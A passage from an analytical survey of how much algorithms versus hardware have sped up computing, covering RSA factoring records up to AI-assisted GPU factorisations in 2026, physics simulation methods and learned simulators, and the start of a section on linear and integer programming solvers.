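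The difference came from the amount of computation, which Grace found had grown ten-thousandfold since 1990. That growth combines faster machines with more machines, because MIPS-years and GHz-years measure work rather than hours, so hardware's share is unclear. A doubling every eighteen months for twenty years would also give a factor of about ten thousand, so Grace suggested that the series may show roughly what people can factor in a fixed amount of calendar time with the hardware of the day.

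That may hold for the long-run average, but it can't explain each step because individual records differed too much in scale. More than 600 volunteers did the sieving for RSA-129 on about 1,600 computers. A much smaller group used about 300 workstations and PCs for RSA-155. RSA-250 took tens of thousands of machines a few months, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

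### The same numbers, then and now

Factoring times for the same number can be compared without a formula. RSA-100, which took a few days on a parallel computer in 1991, is the easiest case because the quadratic sieve is still a good choice for numbers of that length. In 2009 the program Msieve factored it in four hours on a 2.2 GHz Athlon 64. In 2025 the program YAFU took 108 seconds on 32 server cores. That is 133 times faster, but the use of 32 cores could account for up to a factor of 32, which would leave a factor of about four for faster cores and better code combined.

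Stamm-Wilbrandt's *RSA_numbers* helps to separate hardware gains from software gains. He modified Msieve so that different computers would carry out the same sequence of steps, and it factored RSA-100 in 1 hour and 33 minutes on a recent desktop processor, the Ryzen 5 7600X. If the 2009 run used one core and a similar version of the program, the hardware gain per core was about 2.6. The remaining factor of about 1.6 reflects differences between the two programs and between the two newer processors. Factoring 100-digit numbers has become much faster since 2009 mainly because people can use more cores at once.

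RSA-129 shows a larger change. In 2015 one person factored it in about a day on rented cloud computers for about $30, using CADO-NFS, an open-source version of the number field sieve. Much of the saving since 1994 came from two decades of faster and cheaper processors. But the computation needed for RSA-130 in 1996 suggests that switching to the number field sieve had already reduced the work by a factor of about ten.

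The most recent comparison for RSA-155 can't measure progress in algorithms. Heinrichs and Januszewski (*cuda-mpqs*) factored the number on July 14, 2026, with a program that runs entirely on graphics processors. It uses the quadratic sieve, an older method than the number field sieve that the 1999 team used. By the formulas, the quadratic sieve takes about four times as much work at 155 digits, and the difference is probably larger in practice. Any reduction in time since 1999 therefore came from hardware and more efficient code, which also had to make up for the slower method.

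### Software gains on identical processors

Boudot and colleagues, who factored RSA-240 and RSA-250, thought comparing RSA-240 with the ten-year-old RSA-768 record would have "very limited meaning". The discrete logarithm comparison in the previous section is better evidence, because they tested their program on the same model of processor that the other team had used in 2016. On those processors, their program would have needed about 3,100 core-years to collect the relations, against about 4,000 for the other team's easier problem. The threefold gain (about 2.9) therefore came entirely from software.

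Relation collection for the same task took 2,400 core-years on the newer Xeon processors they mostly used, which makes each newer core about 1.3 times as fast as an older one. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 80 percent of the combined hardware and software improvement per core. This leaves out changes in the price of a core and the number of cores on a chip, so hardware's share of the improvement per dollar was probably higher.

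Boudot and colleagues achieved the software gain without a new sieve. They credit careful choices of settings and "folklore ideas" that specialists had known for years. In the discrete logarithm computation, for example, they organised the search around products of two primes instead of single primes. Another researcher had proposed this in 2006 while estimating what it would take to factor a 1,024-bit number, but they knew of no practical computation that had used it before theirs, more than a decade later.

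The team estimated that between RSA-768 and RSA-240, better algorithms sped up factoring itself by a factor of three to four, and faster processors by a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. These estimates are much less certain, for the reason the team gave, but they agree with the discrete logarithm result.

The next record, RSA-250, came three months later, almost entirely from more computation. The announcement in Schneier on Security's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019) gives 800 core-years for sieving and 100 for the linear algebra. For RSA-250, the same team used the same program, with 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the linear algebra. The formula predicts that ten more digits at this length would multiply the work by 2.7, and RSA-250 took about three times as much.

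Technical limits also explain little of the long gap before RSA-240. The 2016 discrete logarithm computation took 5,300 core-years. On the same older processors, and with software 2.9 times less efficient, RSA-240 would have needed about 3,600. A group with comparable resources could therefore have broken the factoring record three years earlier. RSA Laboratories had also withdrawn the remaining prizes by then, which removed one reason to try.

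### The burst of September 2026

RSA-250 remained the record for six and a half years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could check the claim with a single division. The next day, Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, listed the other factor as a record.

Lu did not explain the method at first and joked about using "good old paper and pencil", which led to conflicting reports about whether AI was involved. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted that Devin, Cognition's own AI programming agent, had given conflicting accounts. The article's guess that Lu had tried random primes until one divided the number can't be right, because there are around 10¹²⁷ primes of that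 length.

Lu published a technical account of the RSA-260 factorisation on September 9. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the ordinary number field sieve and a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, running the demanding stages on graphics processors (GPUs). Devin agents helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. AI therefore contributed to the record through programming and operations, while the mathematical method was already familiar.

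The account also gives the cost of each stage, measured in days of work by one graphics processor:

| Stage | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Choosing polynomials | 643 |
| Sieving | 3,813 |
| Linear algebra | 467 |

The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were unique, compared with 8.7 billion and 6.1 billion for RSA-250. Lu's final table had about 656 million rows, against 405 million for RSA-250, but it was sparser, so both tables had roughly 100 billion non-zero entries. The main computation took about two weeks. Lu valued it at about $414,000, at $3.50 per GPU-hour, but it ran on spare capacity in Cognition's clusters. Cognition therefore paid far less than the market price, though it still had to pay for the extra electricity and cooling that busy processors need.

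Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) says he did it "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Claude had helped him adapt CADO-NFS to graphics processors. The computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, using up to 2,048 processors at a time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies Weis as a researcher at Anthropic and reports that he used idle processors.

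Lu then factored RSA-270 on November 12, which the announcement described as "filling in the gap". This didn't set a record because RSA-270, at 895 bits, is smaller than RSA-896, though both have 270 digits. *Is RSA broken?* also lists RSA-270 among the year's factorizations and gives RSA-896 as the public record on December 1.

### Hardware, code, money and attention

The September factorizations took much less processor time than older programs on ordinary processors would have. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250; the formula gives 2.6 times. The RSA-250 program would therefore have needed 7,000 to 8,100 core-years for the sieving and linear algebra for RSA-260. Lu's program completed those stages in 11.7 GPU-years, so each GPU-year replaced 600 to 700 core-years. The same calculation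 for RSA-896 gives 600 to 800 core-years per GPU-year.

These ratios combine the effects of hardware and code. Separating them would require running the RSA-250 program on the new graphics processors and the new program on the old processors, but neither program can run on the other kind of machine without a rewrite. Most of the gain is best described as an interaction between hardware and code, because the old program could not use the graphics processors and much of the new code was useless without them.

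The gain is smaller in money because a graphics processor costs far more per hour than a processor core. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. This is consistent with the ratios above if a core costs about five cents an hour, a plausible cloud price. RSA-250 would have cost about $1.2 million at that price, and RSA-896 about $0.9 million at Lu's price per GPU-hour. These rough conversions suggest that the record rose by 20 digits without a larger budget. A tenfold saving is enough to explain the rise, since a team can then add about 24 digits at the same cost.

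A tenfold saving in six and a half years means the cost halved about every two years, which matches the usual pace of Moore's Law. If Lu's estimate is right, and if the best earlier methods were those of 2020, the average yearly fall in cost was ordinary. It looks sudden because nobody had set a record in the meantime. Graphics processors had been improving throughout that period while the record program still ran on ordinary processors, so moving the sieve to the newer hardware brought several years of progress at once.

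Attention seems to explain much of the timing. Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible", and RSA-250 had shown that a team could assemble a similar amount of computation. The difference in 2026 was that people at two AI companies had access to large numbers of idle graphics processors and to agents that could do much of the programming. RSA-768 has thirteen named contributors and RSA-250 has six, while one person announced each of the 2026 factorizations. Lu released his code on September 25, six days after Weis had factored RSA-896, so the second record did not depend on that release. Two people adapted the same program to graphics processors within weeks of each other, which suggests the job had become much easier, or at least much more attractive.

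It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. No one has reported how long the programming would have taken without the agents, and a specialist team might have done the same work years earlier if it had wanted to. The agents most likely helped by making a demanding project practical for one person. That speeds up progress, but it would appear in the records as a saving in labour rather than a better algorithm.

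Whether September 2026 counts as a jump depends on the threshold and on the earlier rate used for comparison. Between 1994 and 2009, the record rose by 6.6 digits a year. At that rate, the two new records' combined gain of 20 digits equals just over three years of progress. At the rate from 2009 to 2020, it equals eleven years. With a threshold of three years, the gain counts as a jump at both rates, though only barely at the earlier one. With a threshold of ten years, it counts only at the 2009 to 2020 rate.

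Both figures leave out the time that had passed since RSA-250. If the record had kept rising at the slower rate, it would have reached about 262 digits by September 2026, so RSA-260 was on the trend and RSA-896 was about five years ahead of it. At the faster rate, the record would have reached 293 digits, and even RSA-896 was well behind. The record rose by 24 digits in one week of May 2005, more than it did in September 2026, and the next record, RSA-768, added another 32. Large steps are normal in this series because teams choose from a short list of numbers and announce a result only when the whole computation is finished.

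### The cost of 1,024-bit keys

The next important length is 1,024 bits, which some older systems still use for RSA keys. Nobody has publicly factored a general number of that length. According to the formula, it would be about 30 times as hard as RSA-896. With programs as efficient as those of September 2026, factoring one key would take around 900 GPU-years, or about $28 million at Lu's price per GPU-hour. This estimate assumes that the linear algebra would remain manageable for a much larger table.

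In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents and the cryptographers working with them found cheaper ways to factor keys of this length and to forge signatures made with them, Kovacs reports. The $28 million estimate does not account for the cheaper factoring method.

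## Physics simulation: where the speedups came from and how well they are measured

Unlike a factorization, which is either right or wrong, a simulation is always approximate, so anyone can speed it up by accepting a larger error, for example by using a coarser grid. A speedup therefore means little unless the old and new methods reach the same accuracy on the same problem. Some of the largest algorithmic gains in Grace's survey come from physics simulation, with factors in the millions. Specialists understand the methods behind these gains well, but the size of the factor depends heavily on the old method, problem size and accuracy chosen for the comparison.

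### Poisson's equation

Poisson's equation relates a field to its sources, such as an electric potential to charges or a gravitational potential to masses. Many fluid simulations solve it at every time step to find the pressure. Programs that simulate large-scale instabilities in fusion reactors spend most of their running time on equations of this type, according to Jardin's *Towards Comprehensive Simulation of Fusion Plasmas* (2005).

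To solve the equation in a cube, a program uses a grid of n × n × n points. The value at each point must equal the average of its six neighbours plus a term for the source at that point. With n = 64, this gives 262,144 linear equations, each involving at most seven unknowns.

*Elimination*, the method taught in school, uses one equation to express an unknown in terms of the others, substitutes that expression into the remaining equations, and repeats. If the program numbers the points layer by layer, neighbours are at most n² places apart in the list, so all the work stays within a band of that width. Removing one unknown takes about n² × n² = n⁴ operations, and there are n³ unknowns, so the total is about n⁷.

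*Relaxation* starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each value with the one its neighbours imply. A sweep through the grid takes only about n³ operations, but corrections spread slowly, so the basic version, Gauss–Seidel, takes about n² sweeps, or n⁵ operations in total. Over-relaxation, which David Young published in 1954, moves each value further than its neighbours imply. With the right overshoot, it takes about n sweeps, or n⁴ operations. The conjugate gradient method chooses each correction so that it doesn't undo earlier ones. It also takes about n steps, or about √n if each step includes a quick approximate solution of the whole system, which brings the total down to n^3.5.

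None of these iterative methods can reach n³ operations. The textbook *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* explains that any method that computes new values by averaging over neighbouring grid points slows down as the grid grows. A charge in one corner affects the potential in the opposite corner, and that effect has to cross the grid one point at a time.

*Multigrid* gets around this by working on several grids of different coarseness. Relaxation removes jagged errors quickly and smooth ones slowly, but an error that is smooth on a fine grid is jagged on a coarse enough one. For example, one relaxation rule for a single row of points replaces the error at each point with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's error. An error that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears in one sweep. An error shaped like a smooth wave 64 points long shrinks by only 0.24 percent per sweep, so reducing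 it to a tenth takes about 950 sweeps. But if the program keeps only every sixteenth point, the same wave is four points long, and every sweep halves it.

One multigrid cycle, which Keyes, in *Scalable Solver Strategies for MHD*, draws as a V, goes as follows:

1. Run a few relaxation sweeps on the fine grid to remove the jagged part of the error.
2. Calculate how far the current values are from satisfying the equations, and transfer these differences to a grid with half as many points in each direction.
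3. Find the correction on that grid in the same way, moving to coarser and coarser grids until there are so few points that solving the equations directly takes almost no time.
4. Interpolate the correction back to the finer grid, add it, and run a few more sweeps to smooth out the roughness that interpolation introduced.

In three dimensions, each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before. The work on all the grids together is 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7 of the work on the finest, so the coarse grids add only 14 percent. Each cycle reduces the error by about the same factor whatever the grid's size. If the program solves the problem on the coarse grids first and uses the result as its starting guess, a fixed number of cycles is enough, and the total work grows as n³.

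Going from n⁷ to n³ operations reduces the work by a factor of n⁴, or about 17 million when n = 64. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003) uses this example to argue that algorithms have contributed as much as hardware. Keyes, the applied mathematician who edited it, dates the gain to the 36 years from 1948 to 1984. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they also became about 17 million times faster in that time.

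### How much of the 17 million is real

The two factors match exactly because of the choice of grid. Thirty-six years contain 24 doublings, and 64⁴ happens to equal 2²⁴. Other grid sizes give different results:

| Points per side (n) | Algorithmic gain (n⁴) | Algorithms' share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | 40% |
| 32 | 1 million | 45% |
| 64 | 17 million | 50% |
| 256 | 4.3 billion | 57% |
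| 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | 63% |

The share is on a logarithmic scale with hardware fixed at 24 doublings, so it depends on the grid size. Keyes acknowledges this, and calls the 64-point grid a small problem on which the two factors are equal. But elimination has to store the whole band, which at n = 64 means n⁵, or about a billion, numbers, and no computer in 1948 could have held them. The factor of 17 million therefore compares multigrid with a calculation that nobody could have carried out at the time.

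The figure also ignores constant factors. Rice (1976), in *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, estimated the number of multiplications that each method needs for an accuracy of 0.1 percent. Rice's formulas are rough, and he invited corrections, but they include the constants. For n = 64 they give:

| Method | Formula | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
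| Gauss–Seidel relaxation | 18n⁵ | 19 billion |
| Over-relaxation (1954) | 10.5n⁴ | 180 million |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | 7n³ log₂ n | 11 million |

The last method, the Fourier method, writes the field as a sum of waves, which reduces Poisson's equation to one division per wave. It is about 400,000 times faster than elimination on this grid. But Gauss–Seidel relaxation already existed in 1945 and was more than 200 times faster than elimination, so the Fourier method is only about 1,800 times faster than the better of the two old methods.

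The Fourier method also means that nearly all of the gain for this equation on a regular grid had arrived by 1965, two decades before Keyes's end date. Rice's list doesn't include multigrid, but if a multigrid solution takes 30 multiplications per grid point, it needs about 8 million in total, not much less than the Fourier method. Multigrid's advantage is that it also works on irregular shapes and with materials whose properties vary from place to place, where the simple Fourier method fails.

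Rice's own totals hold the accuracy fixed and let the grid change. From 1945 to 1975, they show gains of about 800 in two dimensions and 53,000 in three, each measured from the fastest method of 1945. In three dimensions, a factor of about 270 comes from solving the equations faster on the same grid. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from approximating the equation more accurately, so that 8 points in each direction are enough instead of 30. A comparison on a fixed grid would leave out this second gain. However, the fastest three-dimensional method in Rice's table had been analyzed only in theory, not tested in practice. If Rice had started from elimination, the total would have been 2.7 million.

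Rice estimated a 12-billion-fold speedup for a broader class of equations in three-dimensional regions with curved boundaries. The baseline is elimination on a grid with 800 points in each direction, which would have taken about 150 million years at the 100,000 multiplications per second that Rice assumed for a large computer of 1975. A better approximation near the boundary reaches the same accuracy with only 30 points in each direction, which accounts for a factor of about 2.4 billion. Rice dates this step to 1960 but calls the technique "latent in 1945". Most of the estimated speedup therefore reflects how bad a method someone could have used in 1945 rather than what researchers discovered afterwards.

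Gains in solving one equation also shrink when the solver is part of a larger program. Keyes estimates that large simulations often spend 90 percent of their time solving linear systems. Even an infinitely fast solver would make such a program only ten times faster. In his example from fusion research, replacing the linear solver made the program about five times faster. Researchers usually get the rest of the benefit by running larger or more detailed simulations, which would have been impossible with the old solver.

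### Forces among many particles

In simulations of galaxies and of charged molecules, every particle acts on every other, so a program that adds up all the forces must handle about N²/2 pairs for N particles. A million particles form about 500 billion pairs, and the program has to go through them again at every time step.

The solution is to treat each distant group of bodies as a single body. Suppose two stars of equal mass lie 2 units apart, and a third star lies on the same line, 10 units from their midpoint. Replacing the pair with one star of their combined mass at the midpoint changes the force on the third star by 3 percent. If the third star is 100 units away, the force changes by 0.03 percent.

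Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published the standard *tree code* in 1986. The program divides space into eight cubes, divides each of those into eight, and continues until no cube contains more than one particle. It records the total mass and centre of mass of every cube. To find the force on a particle, it starts with the largest cube. If the cube's width is small compared with its distance from the particle, say less than half, the program treats the cube's contents as one body. Otherwise it applies the same test to the eight smaller cubes inside. Each particle interacts with a number of bodies that grows only as log N, so the total work is proportional to N log N.

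The *fast multipole method*, which Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published in 1987, also groups the particles that the force acts on. The program summarises the field of each cube's contents as a short series, whose first term is the total charge or mass and whose later terms describe how it is spread out. It combines the series of small cubes into series for larger ones. Then it converts each distant cube's series into a description of the field inside the receiving cube, and passes that description down to the smaller cubes and their particles. It calculates forces between individual particles only for near neighbours. Each cube's calculation involves a limited number of other cubes, so the work is proportional to N. Users can make the result as accurate as they want by adding terms to the series.

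How much these methods save depends on the number of particles, N. Suppose a tree code needs 1,000 interactions per particle when N is a million, and that this number grows in proportion to log N. Adding up all pairs then takes 500 times as many interactions as the tree code. The ratio is about 7 for 10,000 particles and more than 300,000 for a billion. With a few hundred particles, adding up all pairs is faster.

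Multigrid and the particle methods both exploit the fact that one region's influence on a distant region is smooth, so a program can describe it accurately with few numbers. The Department of Energy's report attributes the whole series of gains for Poisson's equation to this smoothness. Molecular simulations often combine the approaches by spreading the charges over a grid and solving for the field there with Fourier transforms.

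### Spin models near a phase transition

Physicists study magnets with the Ising model, a lattice of *spins* that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. At low temperatures most spins point the same way, but they become disordered above a critical temperature, which is 2.269 in the usual units for a square lattice.

A Monte Carlo simulation generates random arrangements of the spins, each with the probability it would have at the given temperature, and averages over them. The traditional program picks a spin and calculates how much flipping it would change the energy. It always accepts a flip that lowers the energy. If a flip would raise the energy by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability e^(−ΔE/T).

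This works badly near the critical temperature, where regions of agreeing spins grow as large as the lattice. To reach an independent arrangement, the program must flip whole regions. A spin inside a region agrees with all four of its neighbours, so flipping it raises the energy by 8 units. At the critical temperature, the program accepts such a flip about 3 percent of the time, and the spin usually flips back soon afterwards. Regions therefore change mainly at their edges, which wander slowly. On a square lattice with L spins on a side, the number of sweeps between independent arrangements grows roughly as L^2.17.

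Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way to flip whole regions at once in 1987:

1. Go through all pairs of neighbouring spins that agree, and link each pair with probability 1 − e^(−2/T), which is 59 percent at the critical temperature.
2. Treat all the spins that links connect, directly or through others, as one cluster.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster, and flip all its spins together if it comes up heads.

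The program never rejects a flip. Flipping a cluster may raise the energy along its edge, but the linking probability already accounts for this, because a cluster is less likely to end where many neighbouring spins point the same way as its own. The simulation therefore still produces every arrangement with the correct probability.

With cluster updates, the number of sweeps needed between independent arrangements grows only as about L^0.2, where L is the number of spins on a side of the lattice. When L goes from 64 to 1,024, single-spin updates need about 410 times as many sweeps, while cluster updates need less than twice as many. Ignoring constant factors, cluster updates reduce the number of sweeps by a factor of about 3,600 at L = 64 and 850,000 at L = 1,024. They help little far from the critical temperature, where regions of aligned spins are small or rarely change. They also fail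 for some important materials, such as spin glasses, in which the interactions between neighbouring spins conflict and the clusters grow to cover nearly the whole lattice.

### Landau's figures for spin models

The largest speedups in Grace's physics section are for these spin models. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have sped up the simulations a thousandfold, and better algorithms and theoretical insights brought a further factor of ten million. These figures come from the second volume of the simulation report, which the U.S. Department of Energy published in 2004. The volume credits them to David Landau, a specialist in Monte Carlo methods at the University of Georgia.

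Cluster updates make a large speedup plausible, but they don't reach a factor of ten million on the lattices in the examples above. At the same growth rates, cluster updates alone would reach that factor only on a lattice with about 3,600 spins on a side, or 13 million spins in total, far more than a computer of 1970 could have simulated. On smaller lattices, other advances must have contributed. One was storing many spins in a single computer word and updating them together. Another, from 1988, was reusing a simulation at one temperature to calculate results for nearby temperatures. The volume doesn't break down the factor of ten million by method, and it doesn't give a lattice size or an accuracy.

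The hardware figure of a thousandfold gain in 25 years is surprisingly low, since it means one doubling every two and a half years. One page earlier, the same volume assumes that Moore's Law gives a thousandfold gain in 15 years, which would be about 100,000-fold in 25. If the total gain of ten billion is right and hardware contributed a factor of 100,000, algorithms contributed the same factor, and their share on a logarithmic scale falls from 70 to 50 percent.

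The lower figure, a thousandfold gain, may reflect the computers physicists chose to use rather than the fastest they could have used. A chart elsewhere in the volume plots the performance of Ising simulations against the speed of the computers that ran them, and shows the fastest supercomputers as a separate line. Physicists who moved from the largest machines of 1970 to ordinary workstations would have gained less speed than Moore's Law suggests.

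Landau's claim is therefore best read as an upper estimate for a favourable case. It applies to large lattices near a phase transition, where the old method performed worst and physicists most wanted results.

### The fusion chart

The other measurement in Grace's physics section is a chart of progress in simulating magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 100 million degrees. Stephen Jardin of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory contributed the chart to the second volume, and it also appears in his separate *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin 2003).

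The chart plots "effective speed" over about three decades. This is presumably how fast a computer would have to be to do the same job with the old methods. A straight line shows the growth in hardware speed, and other lines rise above it. Grace read the higher lines as the additional progress in somewhat different applications, and concluded that other improvements had contributed about as much as hardware.

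Jardin discusses the chart's history in two sentences. He says that advances in "formulation and algorithms" had complemented faster hardware and that he expected the trend to continue. Neither the text nor the caption identifies the programs and test problems or says how accurate the results were. It is also unclear whether anyone reran the old programs or whether specialists estimated the gains from formulas. Chacón (2022) still used the chart in *Computational Methods for Fusion Science*, a set of summer school lectures, reproducing it with Jardin's original wording under the title "The power of algorithms!" and adding no data.

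Some of the gain probably came from changes in formulation, which means solving different equations. A full description of a plasma has six dimensions, three for the positions of the particles and three for their velocities. Charged particles circle rapidly around magnetic field lines, and Jardin explained in a 2005 talk that turbulence programs average over this motion, which leaves five dimensions. On a grid with 50 points in each dimension, dropping one cuts the number of grid points by a factor of 50, and the program can also take longer time steps. This is an advance for anyone who studies slow turbulence, but the new program can't be used to study the fast motion it averages over. The speedup therefore differs from that of multigrid, which solves the same equations faster.

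Longer time steps are another likely source of the gains. Jardin's talk lists processes in a fusion reactor that take from less than a billionth of a second to thousands of seconds. A simple program has to take steps short enough to follow the fastest wave, even if that wave is of no interest. An *implicit* method calculates the next state by solving equations that involve the next state itself. Each step takes more work, but the steps can be much longer.

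Keyes and Jardin later made a forecast that includes such methods. They estimated that simulating ITER, a large international reactor under construction in France, would take about a trillion times more computation than existing simulations, and proposed to find this factor within ten years. Hardware was to provide a factor of 1,000 and software a factor of a billion:

| Source | Expected gain |
|---|---|
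| Faster processors | 30 |
| More processors | 30 |
| Finer grids only where needed | 10,000 |
| Implicit time steps | 1,000 |
| More accurate approximations per grid cell | 10 |
| Grids that follow the magnetic field | 10 |

The baseline for the software gains is a program that uses the same fine grid everywhere and the shortest time steps. By the forecast's own figures, less than 1 percent of the reactor's volume needs the fine grid. Nobody would have run such a program on ITER, so the factor of a billion reflects how much computation a sensible design saves over a naive one. It can't be compared with measured hardware gains to show how fast algorithms improve.

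### What an unselected sample would need

The simulation report's origins support Grace's suspicion that its examples are unusually favourable. The report opens with a request for "major new investments" in computational science. Keyes (2003), in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, says it started from the question of what scientists would do with a hundred or a thousand times the computing power. Examples of fast progress help make the case for investment, although an honest advocate could also have chosen them because they were the clearest.

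The second volume mentions problems whose algorithms had improved less. Density functional theory, the standard way to calculate how electrons bind atoms together, took time proportional to N³ for N atoms, so simulating eight times as many atoms took 512 times as long. The time needed for some highly accurate calculations of forces between reacting molecules grew as N⁷ or faster. The contributors called for new algorithms for both, but the volume contains no progress chart for either, so Grace had none to use.

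A fairer sample would have to start from a list of problems made before anyone knew which ones would improve. The usage records of a computing centre would serve well. Researchers could take the programs that used the most hours in, say, 1990, and find out how much computing time the best available programs for the same scientific tasks needed ten and twenty years later. Tasks that scientists abandoned would have to stay in the sample, since otherwise only the successes would remain.

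The researchers would also have to fix the accuracy in advance and compare each new program with the best old one, not the simplest. Running both at several problem sizes would show how the gain grows. They would also have to time whole programs, not only the solvers inside them.

The physics evidence that Grace used includes no study of this kind. The gains from multigrid, tree codes and cluster updates are certain, because mathematics and routine use both confirm them, but we don't know how typical they are of physics simulation as a whole.

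### Learned simulators

The newest speedups come from neural networks. Developers train a network on the output of conventional simulations, or on past observations, until it can predict the result directly. Running the trained network may take a tiny fraction of the time a conventional program needs, but this comparison usually leaves out the computing time spent producing the training data and training the network.

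McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how well such claims hold up for fluids and related systems. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation of this kind and compared the solver's speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported that the learned solver was faster.

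They then applied two rules to the 76 articles. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method had to be efficient for that problem. Sixty of the articles (79 percent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The first rule is easy to break by accident. Developers often generate their training data with a very accurate conventional simulation, and then compare its running time with that of the less accurate network. Giving up accuracy by using a coarser grid would also make the conventional simulation hundreds of times faster.

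The articles that passed reported smaller gains. Only three of the 14 give their main result as a speedup, and those speedups range from 2 to 5 times. Among the articles that failed, claims of 1,000 times or more are common.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons in ten articles with stronger conventional methods. In nine of the ten, the stronger method was at least 100 times faster than the conventional method used in the article, and in seven it beat the learned solver. In one of these cases, the original article had reported a learned solver for Poisson's equation that was two to three times faster than multigrid. McGreivy and Hakim replaced multigrid with a form of elimination, which was faster than both. Elimination is a strong method for small two-dimensional problems, and part of the difference may come from how well the programs were written.

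The review is limited because its ten repeated cases were mostly widely cited articles about simple one- and two-dimensional problems, not a random sample, and because its judgements about the other articles depend on the reviewers' expertise. The reviewers gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. The learned solver still did better in three cases, so at least some of the progress was real.

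Their second rule also applies to older claims. By that rule, the 17-million-fold speedup for Poisson's equation is also measured against a weak baseline, Gaussian elimination.

The case for learned simulators is stronger for molecular forces, because the conventional calculation is so slow. According to the Department of Energy's second volume, from 2004, simulations that calculated the forces from density functional theory were limited to about 100 atoms and 10 trillionths of a second. A network that predicts the forces from the positions of nearby atoms takes time roughly proportional to the number of atoms rather than its cube. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional theory calculations for training these networks. The laboratory said that trained networks could be about 10,000 times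 faster than density functional theory.

Producing the collection took about 6 billion processor hours, or nearly 700,000 core-years, about 250 times the computation used for the RSA-250 factoring record. That much computation was worthwhile only because many groups can reuse the result. The networks reproduce the errors of density functional theory and can make other large errors on molecules unlike those in the training data. They are faster than the general method they replace, but reliable over a narrower range.

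Weather forecasting offers the best test, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days and learned models can be compared with a conventional program that specialists have improved for decades. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model every day alongside its physics-based one. The Centre reported that the learned model was up to 20 percent more accurate on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

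The learned model's grid points are roughly 30 kilometres apart, while those of the physics-based model are 9 kilometres apart. Coarsening a conventional model by that much would cut its computation by a factor of about 37, since it would have about 11 times fewer columns of air and could use time steps about 3.3 times as long. On equal grids, the learned model's speedup would therefore be nearer 30 than 1,000, and part of that comes from running on graphics processors. But a conventional model on the coarser grid would also forecast less accurately. The full factor of about 1,000 is a fair estimate for users who want the large-scale weather several days ahead, because the right comparison for them is between models of equal accuracy. The learned model gives no speedup for users who need detail on a scale of 10 kilometres, because it doesn't produce that forecast.

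The network also still depends on the older methods. Its developers trained it on decades of past weather that a physics-based model had reconstructed from observations, and each forecast starts from a similar reconstruction of the current weather. The speedup came all at once, when the network replaced the step-by-step calculation, and another like it would require another change of method.

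## Linear and integer programming: solver versions compared on one machine

Companies that sell linear and integer programming solvers have kept their old releases and collected their customers' problems, so they can run many years of software on the same computer. The results are easier to compare than those of simulations, because a solver either proves it has found the best solution or fails to. However, most of the long-term record comes from people who were selling the software.

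### How the solvers work

Grötschel (2014), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, introduces the subject with a diet of two foods. In a version with slightly larger requirements, a canteen wants the cheapest combination of x packets of beans and y packets of potatoes, at one euro a packet:

minimise x + y

subject to 2x + y ≥ 4 (protein), x + 2y ≥ 4 (carbohydrate), x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

If the canteen can buy parts of packets, the problem is a linear program, and the best plan is 4/3 packets of each food, for €2.67. If it must buy whole packets, the problem is an integer program. Rounding both amounts down to one packet gives too little food, and rounding both up to two costs €4. The best plan is two packets of one food and one of the other, for €3.

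George Dantzig's *simplex method*, from 1947, uses the fact that if a problem has a best plan, some corner of the region of allowed plans is optimal. Here the corners are (0, 4), (4/3, 4/3) and (4, 0). The method might start at (0, 4), which costs €4, and move along an edge to (4/3, 4/3), where it stops because the next corner costs more. The *dual simplex method*, from 1954, starts with a plan that is too cheap because it breaks some constraints, and repairs it step by step.

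*Interior-point methods* became practical after Narendra Karmarkar's work in 1984. They move through the middle of the region instead of around its edge. A penalty that grows near the boundary keeps the plan inside, and the solver gradually weakens this penalty as the plan approaches the best one. These methods usually take few steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations. A final stage, called crossover, moves the plan to an exact corner.

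*Branch and bound*, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960, handles the whole-number rule. The solver first ignores the rule and gets x = 4/3. Since x must be a whole number, it then creates two subproblems, one with x ≤ 1 and one with x ≥ 2. The best plan with x ≤ 1 is (1, 2), which costs €3 and uses whole packets. The linear program with x ≥ 2 can't get below €3, so the solver can stop. On large problems, the tree of subproblems can grow to millions of nodes.

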